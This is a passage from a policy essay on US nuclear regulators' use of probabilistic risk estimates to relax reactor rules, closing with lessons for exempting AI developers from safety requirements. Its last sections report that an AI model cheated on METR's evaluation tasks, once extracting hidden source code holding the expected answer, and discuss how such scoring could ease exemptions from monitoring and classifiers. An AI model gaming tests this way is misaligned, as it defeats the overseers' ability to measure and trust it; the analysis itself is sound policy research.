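
The ratings are weaker evidence than the shutdown counts because they depend partly on how the NRC grades inspection findings. If the agency grades the same faults more leniently, more reactors end up in the top category.

High output is not a direct measure of safety. NEI argues that a well-run plant is both safe and efficient, and a reactor that rarely breaks down does put less strain on its emergency equipment. But an owner can raise output by delaying a necessary shutdown, as FirstEnergy did at Davis-Besse.

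### What a falling CDF means

NEI's most impressive figure is a fall in risk by a factor of 3 to 7 at a range of representative plants. NEI used the NRC's own risk models and attributed the fall to fewer disturbances and more reliable equipment. Thaggard also reported a large fall in average core damage frequency (CDF) since the plant-by-plant examinations that began in 1988.

A plant's calculated CDF can fall without any physical change to the plant, as may have happened at Watts Bar when its owner revised the figures. Suppose analysts in 1990 had few test results for a pump and cautiously assumed that it would fail one time in 20. Thirty years of records then show that it has failed about one time in 50 all along. When they correct the figure, the calculated risk of every accident that depends on the pump failing drops by 60 per cent, although the pump is no better. Falling CDFs usually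 reflect both better plants and better information, but only the improvements to plants make people safer.

Thaggard also warned that the fall he reported covers only accidents that begin inside the plant. If a plant's CDF from those accidents dropped from 5 to 1 in 100,000 a year, that would be a fivefold improvement. But if fires, earthquakes and floods from outside add a constant 4 in 100,000, the plant's total CDF drops only from 9 to 5 in 100,000, less than a twofold improvement.

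Even a real fivefold improvement would not show that the relaxations did no harm. Suppose a plant's total CDF fell from 50 in a million to 10 in a million while its owner obtained relaxations that added 2.5 in a million. Without them, the CDF would have fallen to 7.5 in a million. The plant would be much safer than before, but a quarter of its remaining risk would come from the relaxations.

### Other reasons why plants improved

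NEI itself gives several reasons besides risk-informed regulation for the improvement in plant safety. One is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry's chief executives set up over 40 years ago to push one another towards higher standards. The institute combines shutdowns, equipment performance, radiation doses and other measures into an index. By the time of NEI's report, a plant that outscored only a quarter of the others was doing better on this index than the median plant had in 2006. NRC staff attributed improving trends to both industry initiatives and the agency's oversight.

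Research probably helped too. At the NRC's *Briefing on Nuclear Regulatory Research Program* (2019), Neil Wilmshurst told the commissioners that a good part of the rise in capacity factors came from research and development. He was speaking for the Electric Power Research Institute, which does such research.

The averages might also have improved because the worst plants closed. NEI calculated the average results from the NRC's oversight programme with and without the plants that had since shut, and found little difference. This is good evidence that closures do not explain the improvement in those results, but the check did not cover the CDF figures.

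The best evidence on any single cause concerns the electricity market. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of US reactors to independent producers that sold power on competitive markets. Critics such as James Riccio of Public Citizen feared that competition would make owners cut corners. Hausman (2014) tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* using difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the sold plants with the change at other plants over the same years.

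For example, suppose unplanned shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at reactors that were sold, and from 0.9 to 0.7 at the rest. The fall of 0.2 at the unsold reactors is an estimate of how much shutdowns would have fallen at the sold ones anyway, through better equipment, industry pressure or changes in NRC policy. That leaves a fall of 0.3 to attribute to the sales. The method works only if shutdowns would have changed by about the same amount in both groups without the sales.

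Hausman found that safety improved and the reactors produced more electricity after they were sold and price regulation ended. In her summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, she concludes more cautiously that safety had not worsened and might have improved. She explains that managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents because a reactor that is shut down produces no electricity to sell.

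Her result weakens Riccio's argument that market pressure was bound to make plants less safe, and supports Ralph Beedle's reply that owners had financial reasons to avoid accidents. But it does not measure the effect of risk-informed regulation. The NRC offered its relaxations to both groups of plants, so any harm they caused equally in both would not show up in the comparison.

### What NRC staff expected in 1999

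Critics often point out that the NRC's own staff expected the new approach to erode safety. This claim is based on a survey reported in *NRC Staff Have Not Fully Accepted Planned Changes* (2000) by GAO, Congress's auditor. In August and September 1999, GAO surveyed 1,581 employees whose jobs would involve carrying out the NRC's reforms, and 1,076 (68 per cent) replied. The Center for Public Integrity reported in 2011 that 60 per cent of respondents had predicted that the risk-informed approach would "reduce plant safety margins".

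That is not quite what GAO found, because the question was about the new system for overseeing reactors, which is only one part of risk-informed regulation. GAO's 60 per cent also excluded everyone who had neither agreed nor disagreed, did not know or did not answer. When GAO asked about the effect of risk-informed regulation itself on safety, the answers were much more favourable.

| Answer | "The new reactor oversight process will reduce safety margins" | Effect of risk-informed regulation on nuclear safety |
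|---|---|---|
| Critical | Agree: 275 (26 per cent) | Mostly negative: 212 (20 per cent) |
| Favourable | Disagree: 182 (17 per cent) | Mostly positive: 516 (48 per cent) |
| Neutral | 164 (15 per cent) | 250 (23 per cent) |
| Did not know or did not answer | 455 (42 per cent) | 98 (9 per cent) |

In its original summary, GAO made clear that the 60 per cent referred to staff who had expressed an opinion. Its testimony to Congress two months later was less precise and gave the figure for staff "who responded to questions about this oversight process" (GAO, March 2000), which may have contributed to the confusion.

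The inspectors stationed at plants were more worried than their colleagues. Of the 129 who replied, 70 per cent thought the new system might fail to identify and halt declining performance, compared with 36 per cent in the office that had developed it. Nearly two-thirds of the inspectors thought the system set the threshold for a significant finding too high. The inspectors knew the plants best, though many also feared losing inspection hours. The GAO testimony mentions an NRC survey in which 70 per cent of staff with an opinion doubted that the system would pick up declining performance. Public Citizen, citing a trade newsletter's account of an internal survey, said almost 45 per cent of regional staff doubted that the system would catch failures before safety margins had shrunk significantly.

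All of these answers were predictions, because at the time of GAO's survey the NRC was still trying out the oversight system at 13 plants. It did not extend the system to the rest until April 2000. NRC managers said the staff would naturally be sceptical until they had seen how it worked. Davis-Besse later became a good example for the sceptics, because it had received green grades before workers found the cavity, but one plant is not enough to tell whether they were right about the others. They could also have been right that margins would shrink but wrong about risk, if the margins shrank mostly where they were wider than necessary.

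Such opinions can be far from the outcome. In the same survey, 39 per cent of respondents thought the restructuring of the electricity industry was mostly bad for nuclear safety and only 13 per cent thought it was mostly good, but Hausman's later comparison found an improvement.

It would have been more useful to ask the inspectors again after five years, this time about what they had seen instead of what they expected. The questions could have included whether they had dropped a concern they would have pursued under the old system, and whether the equipment later failed.

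### Better evidence

The most direct test would compare how often equipment failed before and after its requirements were relaxed. Much of the data already exists. Idaho National Laboratory's *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Analysis and Trend Summary*, for instance, covers trends in equipment reliability and the frequency of disturbances through 2020. But a fleet-wide average can hide a problem at the plants whose requirements were relaxed. Researchers would need to match each plant's failures to the dates of its relaxations, then apply Hausman's method, using plants that had not yet made the change for comparison. They would also need to account for the possibility that better-run plants applied first.

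They would also have to choose their measure carefully. In the earlier pump example, testing every quarter instead of every month raised the pump's chance of failing in an emergency from 5 to 7 per cent. Yet among 100 such pumps, the number of failed tests would fall from about 72 a year to 40. Hidden faults would develop as often as before, about 24 a year, but other failures during tests would drop from 48 to 16 because there would be a third as many tests. Anyone who counted only failures would conclude that the pumps had become more reliable. But the proportion of tests that failed would rise from 6 to 10 per cent, indicating that the pumps had become less reliable.

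Longer allowed outage times can affect the records in a similar way. If a plant may keep a diesel out of service for 20 days instead of three, a ten-day outage is no longer a violation that the licensee must report. The precursor programme begins with those reports, so a drop in reports can partly reflect looser rules.

Some of the existing measures may soon disappear. In April 2026 NEI asked the NRC to drop its indicator for unplanned shutdowns with complications, in which other things at the plant also go wrong. Riti (2026), in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, argues that inspectors already follow up every unplanned shutdown and that a separate indicator counts them all. He adds that licensees keep having to ask what qualifies as a complication, and that nobody can tie the indicator's threshold to a change in CDF. These are reasonable arguments for dropping it from day-to-day oversight.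 However, a shutdown in which other equipment also fails is closer to an accident than a routine shutdown is. The indicator also does not depend on a PRA, which makes it particularly useful for checking whether decisions based on PRAs have made plants less safe.

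## Relaxation without risk estimates, and risk estimates without relaxation

The record doesn't support the view that PRA leads regulators to relax their rules. If PRA did this, they would seldom relax rules without it, and countries that require it would relax theirs the most. But the NRC made one of its largest cuts to licence requirements around 1990 with little help from PRA, and it has justified most of the changes it has made or proposed since 2025 on grounds of cost, speed or clarity. Finland requires PRA of every reactor owner, and its regulator has used PRA to get old reactors improved.

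### The 40 per cent cut in shutdown conditions

Every US reactor licence comes with technical specifications, which list what must work for the plant to run. The NRC calls most of these entries limiting conditions for operation. If an emergency pump breaks, for example, the licensee must repair it within a fixed number of days or shut the reactor down. In December 1999 Public Citizen complained that the NRC had cut these conditions by 40 per cent purely to help the industry's finances, and James Riccio repeated the figure to the commissioners six months later.

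The figure is about right. When NRC staff reviewed the standard specifications in 1988, they concluded that 35 to 45 per cent of the conditions could be removed, depending on the reactor's manufacturer. For Westinghouse reactors, 73 of the 165 conditions could be removed. The NRC settled its policy in 1993, and licensees could then adopt the shorter lists at their plants.

The "cut" conditions actually moved into documents that the licensee controls, mostly the plant's safety analysis report, according to NRC's *Efficient Adoption of Improved Standard Technical Specifications*. A licensee can change what that report describes without asking the NRC first, provided the change passes the tests in 10 CFR 50.59. At Babcock & Wilcox reactors, the conditions that could move included those for fire hoses, sprinklers, chlorine detectors and earthquake instruments. The licensee still had to maintain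 its sprinklers, but a broken one no longer started a countdown to shutdown. Changing the arrangements also no longer required a licence amendment, which members of the public can contest. The move loosened the requirements and took away some of the NRC's power to enforce them.

PRA played only a small part in deciding what to move. The staff kept a condition if it met any of three deterministic tests, which covered instruments that detect coolant leaks, the starting conditions that engineers assume when they analyse a design-basis accident, and the main equipment for coping with one. The policy also named four systems to keep because of operating experience and PRA. No licensee had to produce a PRA of its own plant.

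The staff then checked the list of candidates for removal against risk studies, which gave them reasons to keep some. They kept the instruments for shutting a reactor down from outside the control room solely because of risk, since a fire could make them essential. They also rejected the industry's view that certain accident monitors were unimportant, because recent PRAs had shown how much depended on operators knowing what was happening. In 1993 the NRC made risk a fourth test, which could justify keeping a condition but not removing one.

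So Commissioner McGaffigan was right that the NRC had not made most of these cuts on risk-informed grounds. PRA made the reduction slightly smaller, and may also have made it easier to defend, because the staff could say they had checked it against the known risks.

The deterministic tests were not especially good at identifying what mattered for safety. They kept the hydrogen recombiners, which the NRC later found did almost nothing for safety, although the staff were willing to reconsider these plant by plant. They dropped the conditions for sprinklers and fire-barrier seals, although fire later turned out to be one of the largest risks at many plants.

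Public Citizen said that the NRC had never meant the new specifications to improve safety. In May 1988, however, the NRC had told the reactor owners' groups that it expected fewer disturbances from forced shutdowns, less testing at full power and a better use of everyone's time. These changes would benefit safety if they happened, but the NRC's predictions did not come from a calculation of plant risk.

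### What justifies the changes ordered in 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. It required the NRC to revise all its regulations, with proposals due in nine months and final rules in 18, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The deadline for final rules was 23 November 2026. In March, NRC officials still expected to meet it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The NRC finished several procedural rules in time, but not the main changes to reactor safety, radiation and security. The expected dates below come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which draws on the NRC's schedule as of 1 September.

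| Change | Main justification | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End of the aircraft-impact assessment rule | Duplication and age | Final since April |
| Reuse of Energy and War Department reactor data | Speed | Final in October |
| Faster contested hearings | Speed | Final; applies to new cases from 3 December |
| Smaller role for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | The order itself; efficiency | Takes effect 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections |
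| More radioactive material exempt from licensing | Dose | Direct final rule issued in October |
| New security requirements | Efficiency | Proposed; final expected 12 January 2027 |
| End of "as low as reasonably achievable" | Clarity; the order's view of radiation science | Proposed; final expected 17 February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing: alternatives to fixed criteria | PRA results | Proposed; final expected 26 February 2027 |
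| Reactor licensing: earlier construction, longer licences | Cost and speed | Same proposal |

Only one row depends mainly on PRA. The NRC describes nearly all of these rules as "deregulatory" in a regulatory plan it drew up under another presidential order, which requires agencies to report what each rule costs or saves. The one exception on its list was the annual update of its fees. The word refers to cost there, so the NRC has accepted the label in only one of the four senses its critics have in mind.

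The NRC's proposal to exempt more radioactive material from licensing shows how loosely the agency now uses the term "risk-informed". The proposed rule would remove the licence requirement for quantities below the values in an existing table. The NRC calls this more risk-informed, but *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (National Law Review, 2026) points out that the agency originally drew up the table to decide which containers need warning labels. The values reflect possible radiation doses, but they don't come from a model of accidents and their probabilities.

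PRA applies even less to security. The NRC has "rebaselined" its security programmes, according to a September letter to its chairman, Ho Nieh, posted on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website (2026). One contested change ends NRC-led mock-attack inspections, in which a trained team tries to reach a plant's vital equipment. Analysts can estimate a pump's failure rate from its test records, but nobody has a comparable figure for sabotage, because an attacker picks the weakest point and the worst moment. Whatever the merits of the change, the NRC could not have justified it with a core damage frequency.

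### The reactor-licensing proposal

Under the July 2026 proposal on reactor licensing, an applicant could propose a risk-informed alternative to any of the fixed criteria it has to meet, and numerical thresholds in draft guidance would determine which accidents a design has to withstand. Other provisions have little to do with accident risk. A company could start building a plant once the NRC had accepted its application for review, and renewed licences would last longer. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* estimates net savings of $1.86 billion for the agency and the industry, or $802 million after discounting future savings at 7 per cent a year.

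The proposed change that looks smallest may matter most to existing plants. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a licensee needs the NRC's approval for any plant change that would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident or the likelihood of an equipment failure. The proposal would let licensees use PRA results to show that an increase is minimal. They could do the same for changes to the conditions that were moved into the safety analysis reports after 1988.

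PRA could now extend the 1988 relaxation, which did not need it. Suppose a licensee wants to inspect its sprinklers less often and uses its PRA to estimate the added risk at 1 in 10 million a year. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, an NRC reviewer would check that figure and ask about defence in depth and safety margins. But if the added risk counted as minimal, the licensee could make the change without first sending the NRC its calculation. If the NRC's own estimate would have been eight times higher, as with the yellow and red findings that David Lochbaum compared, nobody would find out unless an inspector later chose to examine that change.

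The proposal would also loosen the rules on where reactors may be built. The NRC would still prefer thinly populated areas but would allow a reactor in a denser one if an assessment of "societal risks and societal benefits" justified it. This resembles the cost-benefit test that Riccio wanted applied to relaxations.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance supports nuclear power but has reservations about the proposed rules. In its *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, the group says it thinks many of them would make licensing more efficient, but it wants "guardrails" and asks the NRC to publish what its staff send to the commissioners. In the Senate letter, senators ask whether the NRC has assessed the combined effect of changing 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents at once, as Regulatory Guide 1.174 calls for when a licensee makes many small changes.

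### The dose rule: a risk estimate that points the other way

For about 50 years the NRC has required licensees to keep radiation doses below fixed limits and as low as reasonably achievable, a principle known as ALARA. The limits are 5 rem a year for a worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public. A whole-body CT scan gives about 1 rem. The NRC now proposes to drop ALARA and keep the limits, with stricter precautions as a worker's dose approaches them. It would also let licensees ask for some workers to receive up to 10 rem in a year, as long as they receive no more than 25 rem over five years.

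In an interview reported in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, Nieh compared ALARA to telling drivers on a road with a limit of 55 miles per hour to go as slowly as reasonably achievable. He said nobody would know whether that meant 50 or 25, and that such ambiguity made it hard to design the new reactors the country urgently needed for data centres and industry. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, agreed that the standard was too vague and said it had forced companies to adopt ever stricter measures.

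Edwin Lyman of UCS thinks ALARA should stay. He said it had brought doses down to very low levels, and that without it companies would lose an incentive to keep them there. According to McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, the NRC expects the remaining standards and industry practice to help keep doses low, and Nieh expects no major changes at existing large plants.

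Lyman's best argument comes from the NRC's own risk model. The executive order called the thinking behind ALARA "flawed", but the NRC decided to keep the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, however small the dose. Suppose 1,000 workers at a plant receive an average of 0.1 rem a year, and without ALARA the average drifts up to 0.3 rem. Although nobody would come near the dose limit, the workers would together receive an extra 200 rem a year. At a typical estimate of five fatal cancers per 10,000 rem of combined dose, that would cause about one death every ten years.

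Nieh could reply that preventing this death might cost more than it is worth, and that a rule with no stopping point is a poor way to decide. That argument about cost and clarity is reasonable, but it does not rest on a finding that low doses are harmless. The NRC has not adopted such a finding, so its risk estimate counts against the relaxation it has proposed.

In July Senator Patty Murray asked for more time for public comment. Nieh (2026) refused, saying that 45 days was enough.

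### The Energy Department's directives

The Energy Department authorises some demonstration reactors under its own directives. It has been rewriting those directives and has already dropped ALARA. Its standards now matter more for commercial plants because a rule the NRC completed in October lets applicants reuse analyses and test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the War Department has authorised.

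UCS was among the opponents. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that critics worried about classified data, weaker independent oversight, and differences between the departments' risk thresholds and those for civilian reactors. Supporters, including the reactor developers Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, called the traditional route slow and expensive. The NRC answered that applicants must still meet all its requirements, and added a subsection to the rule to say so.

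This is a good answer legally, but in practice it depends on whether reviewers have the time and experience to disagree with another department's analysis. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving the NRC were "the very senior, most experienced folks". In November the House of Representatives passed a bill that would make the Energy Department disclose more about some of its authorisations (Keith 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*). That would help outsiders check the department's analyses whether or not the NRC had time to.

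### Could risk-informed regulation hold relaxation back?

Arguably, risk-informed regulation now restrains a government that wants to loosen rules faster. Congress told the NRC in 2024 to consider the benefits of nuclear power, and the executive order adds deadlines and a demand for efficiency. An efficient regulator would ask whether each layer of protection is worth its cost. Under risk-informed regulation, the regulator also asks whether enough layers would remain without it, which can lead to a different answer.

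Suppose a backup pump costs $2 million a year, and removing it would raise the core damage frequency (CDF) by 5 in 10 million per year. If a core-damage accident costs $100 billion, the pump prevents only $50,000 of expected damage a year, so removing it would be efficient. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the increase in risk is very small and would be acceptable. But if the pump is the only backup for an essential function, removing it could fail the separate defence-in-depth condition, and the licensee would have to keep paying for it.

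The staff showed this kind of restraint in 1988 when it kept the shutdown instruments, although it did so because of the risk estimate. It is also telling that the Senate letter and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance both ask the NRC to remain risk-informed while calling for more safeguards.

The restraint works only if someone other than the licensee applies it. Under the proposed change to 10 CFR 50.59, the licensee would often judge its own figures. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would also do less. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would no longer automatically see licence renewals, would end its three-yearly reviews of NRC safety research, and would lose its right to a reply within 90 days when it recommends a new rule. Nieh says the change will focus the committee on novel and important questions,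 and its chairman, Greg Halnon, supports it.

### Finland and Britain

The Loviisa plant on Finland's southern coast has two Soviet-designed reactors that started up in 1977 and 1980. Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, began requiring PRAs in the 1980s, and reactor owners have to keep them up to date. Finnish law also requires safety to be as high as reasonably achievable. So if a PRA reveals a weakness, the owner has to consider what it can reasonably do about it, even if the plant already complies with every specific rule.

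Over the following decades Loviisa's owner, now called Fortum, made many physical changes to the plant. It added a separate backup supply of feedwater, and equipment to control hydrogen and keep a melted core inside the reactor vessel. After Fukushima it built air-cooled units that can remove heat if ice, algae or an oil spill blocks the plant's seawater supply. The calculated core damage frequency fell considerably during this work, though not every change came from the PRA.

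As at American plants, comparing the first and latest CDF would not accurately measure the benefit of the modifications, because the models changed along with the plant. A fair test would compare results from the same model with and without the modifications. Still, pumps and cooling units are better evidence of improvement than a revised calculation like the one at Watts Bar.

Finnish owners have used PRA to reduce work as well, for example by concentrating pipe inspections where a break would matter most. But they do so under a law that also presses them to make improvements, whereas an American licensee can normally request less work without offering improvements in return.

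British law makes the difference easier to calculate. An operator must reduce risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The law sets no fixed ratio, but if an inspector drew the line at five to one, the operator of the American plant described earlier would have to make all five improvements and could make none of the five relaxations. Each improvement costs $3 million and prevents $1 million of expected damage, a ratio of three to one. Each relaxation saves $4 million and adds $1 million of expected damage, a ratio of four to one.

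From the same PRA, the American rules tend to produce the five relaxations and none of the improvements, and the British rule would produce the reverse. But if the inspector set the threshold at two to one, the operator could refuse all the improvements and might be allowed the relaxations. "Grossly disproportionate" is about as vague as the "reasonably achievable" that Nieh wants to remove, and in this example its interpretation determines which changes are made.

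These comparisons are good evidence that PRA can support improvements as readily as relaxations, but much weaker evidence that the United States would get Finland's results by copying Finland's rules. Finland has only five power reactors, so its regulator can follow each one closely. An old Soviet design also probably left more to fix than most American plants had by 1995, and Finland's government and reactor owners may have had different goals from their American counterparts.

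Comparing the NRC with itself over time avoids some of these problems. Around 1995, the NRC shifted from using PRA to add requirements to using it to relax them. The backfit rule stayed much the same, so neither PRA nor that rule can explain the change on its own. The NRC may already have closed the largest gaps, or its commissioners may have wanted to use PRA for a different purpose.

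## What the nuclear record implies for trimming AI safety rules by risk estimate

The NRC had fixed rules long before it let licensees use risk estimates to loosen them. Governments have only begun to write safety rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and developers may eventually ask for a similar arrangement. The law would require a minimum safeguard from every developer. A developer would then calculate how much more likely serious harm would be if its own model lacked that safeguard. If the increase were below a set limit, the regulator would excuse the developer from the requirement.

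Suppose the law requires a classifier, a second program that reads each request to a model and blocks those for help with biological weapons. A developer argues that its model has too little knowledge of biology for the classifier to matter. The developer estimates that switching the classifier off would add 1 in 10 million to the annual probability of a mass-casualty attack, and asks permission to do so. The request has the same form as a nuclear licensee's request to test a pump less often.

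Under their own safety policies, AI developers already use test results to decide which safeguards to adopt, typically adding a set of precautions when they find evidence of a dangerous capability. But the proposal to trim safety rules by risk estimate only makes sense where the law sets a minimum, because a company that chooses its own precautions doesn't need an exemption.

### Few AI laws prescribe a safeguard

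The main laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to plan, publish and report. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026) and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, describe the state laws in the table.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties of developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | In force | Evaluate models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, keep models adequately secure |
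| California, SB 53 | In force since January | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents |
| Illinois | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 | Safety framework, incident reports, yearly independent audit of compliance |
| Connecticut | Adopted | Internal channels for reporting risks, protection for whistleblowers |

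The EU's requirement for adequate security comes closest to a technical minimum, but it doesn't specify a particular measure. The EU also bans some uses of AI outright, but these fixed rules don't specify which safeguards a general-purpose model must have. California leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as trusting developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims.

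Most places, then, have not yet set a floor. A developer that writes its own safety framework can change it, much as a licensee can change the conditions that the NRC moved out of reactor licences. The developer may have to explain the change publicly, but it doesn't have to show that the added risk is small.

That could change soon. In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 18 November, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

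A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues think it is unclear what Congress will do about AI and say the states may move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

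If a legislature sets its first minimum technical requirements and creates an exemption procedure at the same time, the regulator will have to judge the value of a safeguard before anyone has seen it work. By contrast, the NRC had decades of operating experience with its rules by 1995. It could also compare a relaxation with a definite alternative, as it does in the fire programme.

### What else the NRC had

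The NRC had chosen core damage as the event to count and had decided how large an increase in its frequency it would normally accept. AI law has only part of this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state doesn't specify how often such an event would be tolerable.

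Developers haven't settled the question for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company zero on stating the risk it would tolerate as a probability and a severity. A single figure might not be suitable anyway. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that one AI risk can consist of a family of interacting scenarios, and warns that a numerical score can hide uncertainty behind false precision.

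Failure data are a bigger problem. Core damage is rare too, but reactor analysts can estimate its frequency from the failure rates of pumps and diesel generators, which fail often enough to count. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this method doesn't carry over to AI. Developers train a model instead of assembling it from parts with known failure rates, and a capable model may fail in a way that isn't on any event tree. The paper therefore uses broad probability bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. That is sensible, but such a band would be too wide for Regulatory Guide 1.174, whose "very small" and "not normally considered" categories are only a factor of ten apart.

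Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, are more sceptical. They argue that analysts have failed to anticipate many of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so no one has a full list of events to assign probabilities to. They propose that some people invent detailed scenarios and others independently estimate the likelihood and damage, though they accept that this won't remove the uncertainty. David Lochbaum and others made a similar complaint about reactor PRAs, but reactor analysts could at least list the parts of the machine they were studying.

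Cyberattacks are probably the best documented of the severe risks, but the records are still poor. When Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models of such attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, they found that attackers seldom publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet.

Analysts also have to decide how the steps of an attack are related. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report that most current AI risk models treat the steps as independent. But a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Suppose an attack has three steps, and analysts think a new AI model is equally likely to give the attacker an 80 per cent chance at every step or a 20 per cent chance at every step. The average chance at each step is 50 per cent, so treating the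 steps as independent gives a 12.5 per cent chance of success. The correct answer is 26 per cent, because a model that helps with one step helps with them all. Assuming independence therefore cuts the estimated risk by about half. The NRC made much the same mistake with the two diesel generators at Prairie Island.

Reviewers can check a reactor PRA against a published standard, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI. The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to model large-scale risks using "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues say that the code doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on what they are. Reviewers also can't test forecasts of catastrophe against outcomes, because the catastrophes haven't happened. The workshop suggested partial checks, such as testing how much the estimate changes when one input changes, or comparing a single step with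 an experiment.

The nine cyberattack models show the kind of mistake a standard would need to catch. Murray and colleagues asked human experts to estimate the effect of AI in one scenario and used AI-simulated experts for the rest. Current AI increased expected losses in seven scenarios and reduced them in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable attackers. The simulated experts suggested that current AI tools might hinder attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average.

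A hypothetical example shows how that happens. Without AI, nine attacks in ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $100 million, for an average of $10.9 million. An estimator then leaves out the rare disaster and says that an attack with AI will cost about $2 million. The typical loss has doubled, but the expected loss appears to have fallen by more than 80 per cent. A developer could cite that result as proof that its safeguards were unnecessary. Murray and colleagues make no such claim, and they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

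An AI regulator would also need a risk estimate from someone other than the applicant, since the industry's risk estimates for serious reactor findings were usually far below the NRC's. The NRC has its own plant models, but outside evaluators of AI depend on developers for access. The research organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR (2026) says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

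### Two estimates that depend on a choice

METR's result for the same model shows how much one scoring decision can change an estimate. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

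| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. If a law required developers to log and review everything a model did on their own computers once its time horizon passed 40 hours, OpenAI could request an exemption using the standard score but not using either of the others. The standard score is the lowest because it counts every attempt to cheat as a failure. Cheating is one of the things the monitoring is meant to catch, yet a developer could find it easier to get an exemption for a model that cheated more.

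Such a range probably could not justify removing any safeguard. METR concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based that on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A regulator might reasonably rely on that judgement when deciding whether to add a precaution against automated research, but not as a reason to stop monitoring for cheating.

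The second estimate comes from a much more careful experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks similar to those needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models from the summer of 2025 with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

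There were too few successes for this comparison to show much. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about 64 per cent of the time. The researchers then pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

A developer might use this ratio to argue for switching off a classifier. Suppose the chance that novices with only the internet carry out a mass-casualty attack is 1 in a million a year, an unfiltered model multiplies that chance by the trial's ratio, and the regulator borrows the NRC's limit of 1 in a million for a very small increase.

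| Ratio | Change in yearly probability without the classifier | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | Falls by 0.26 in a million | The classifier makes things worse |
| 1.42 | Rises by 0.42 in a million | Very small increase |
| 2.62 | Rises by 1.62 in a million | Over the limit |

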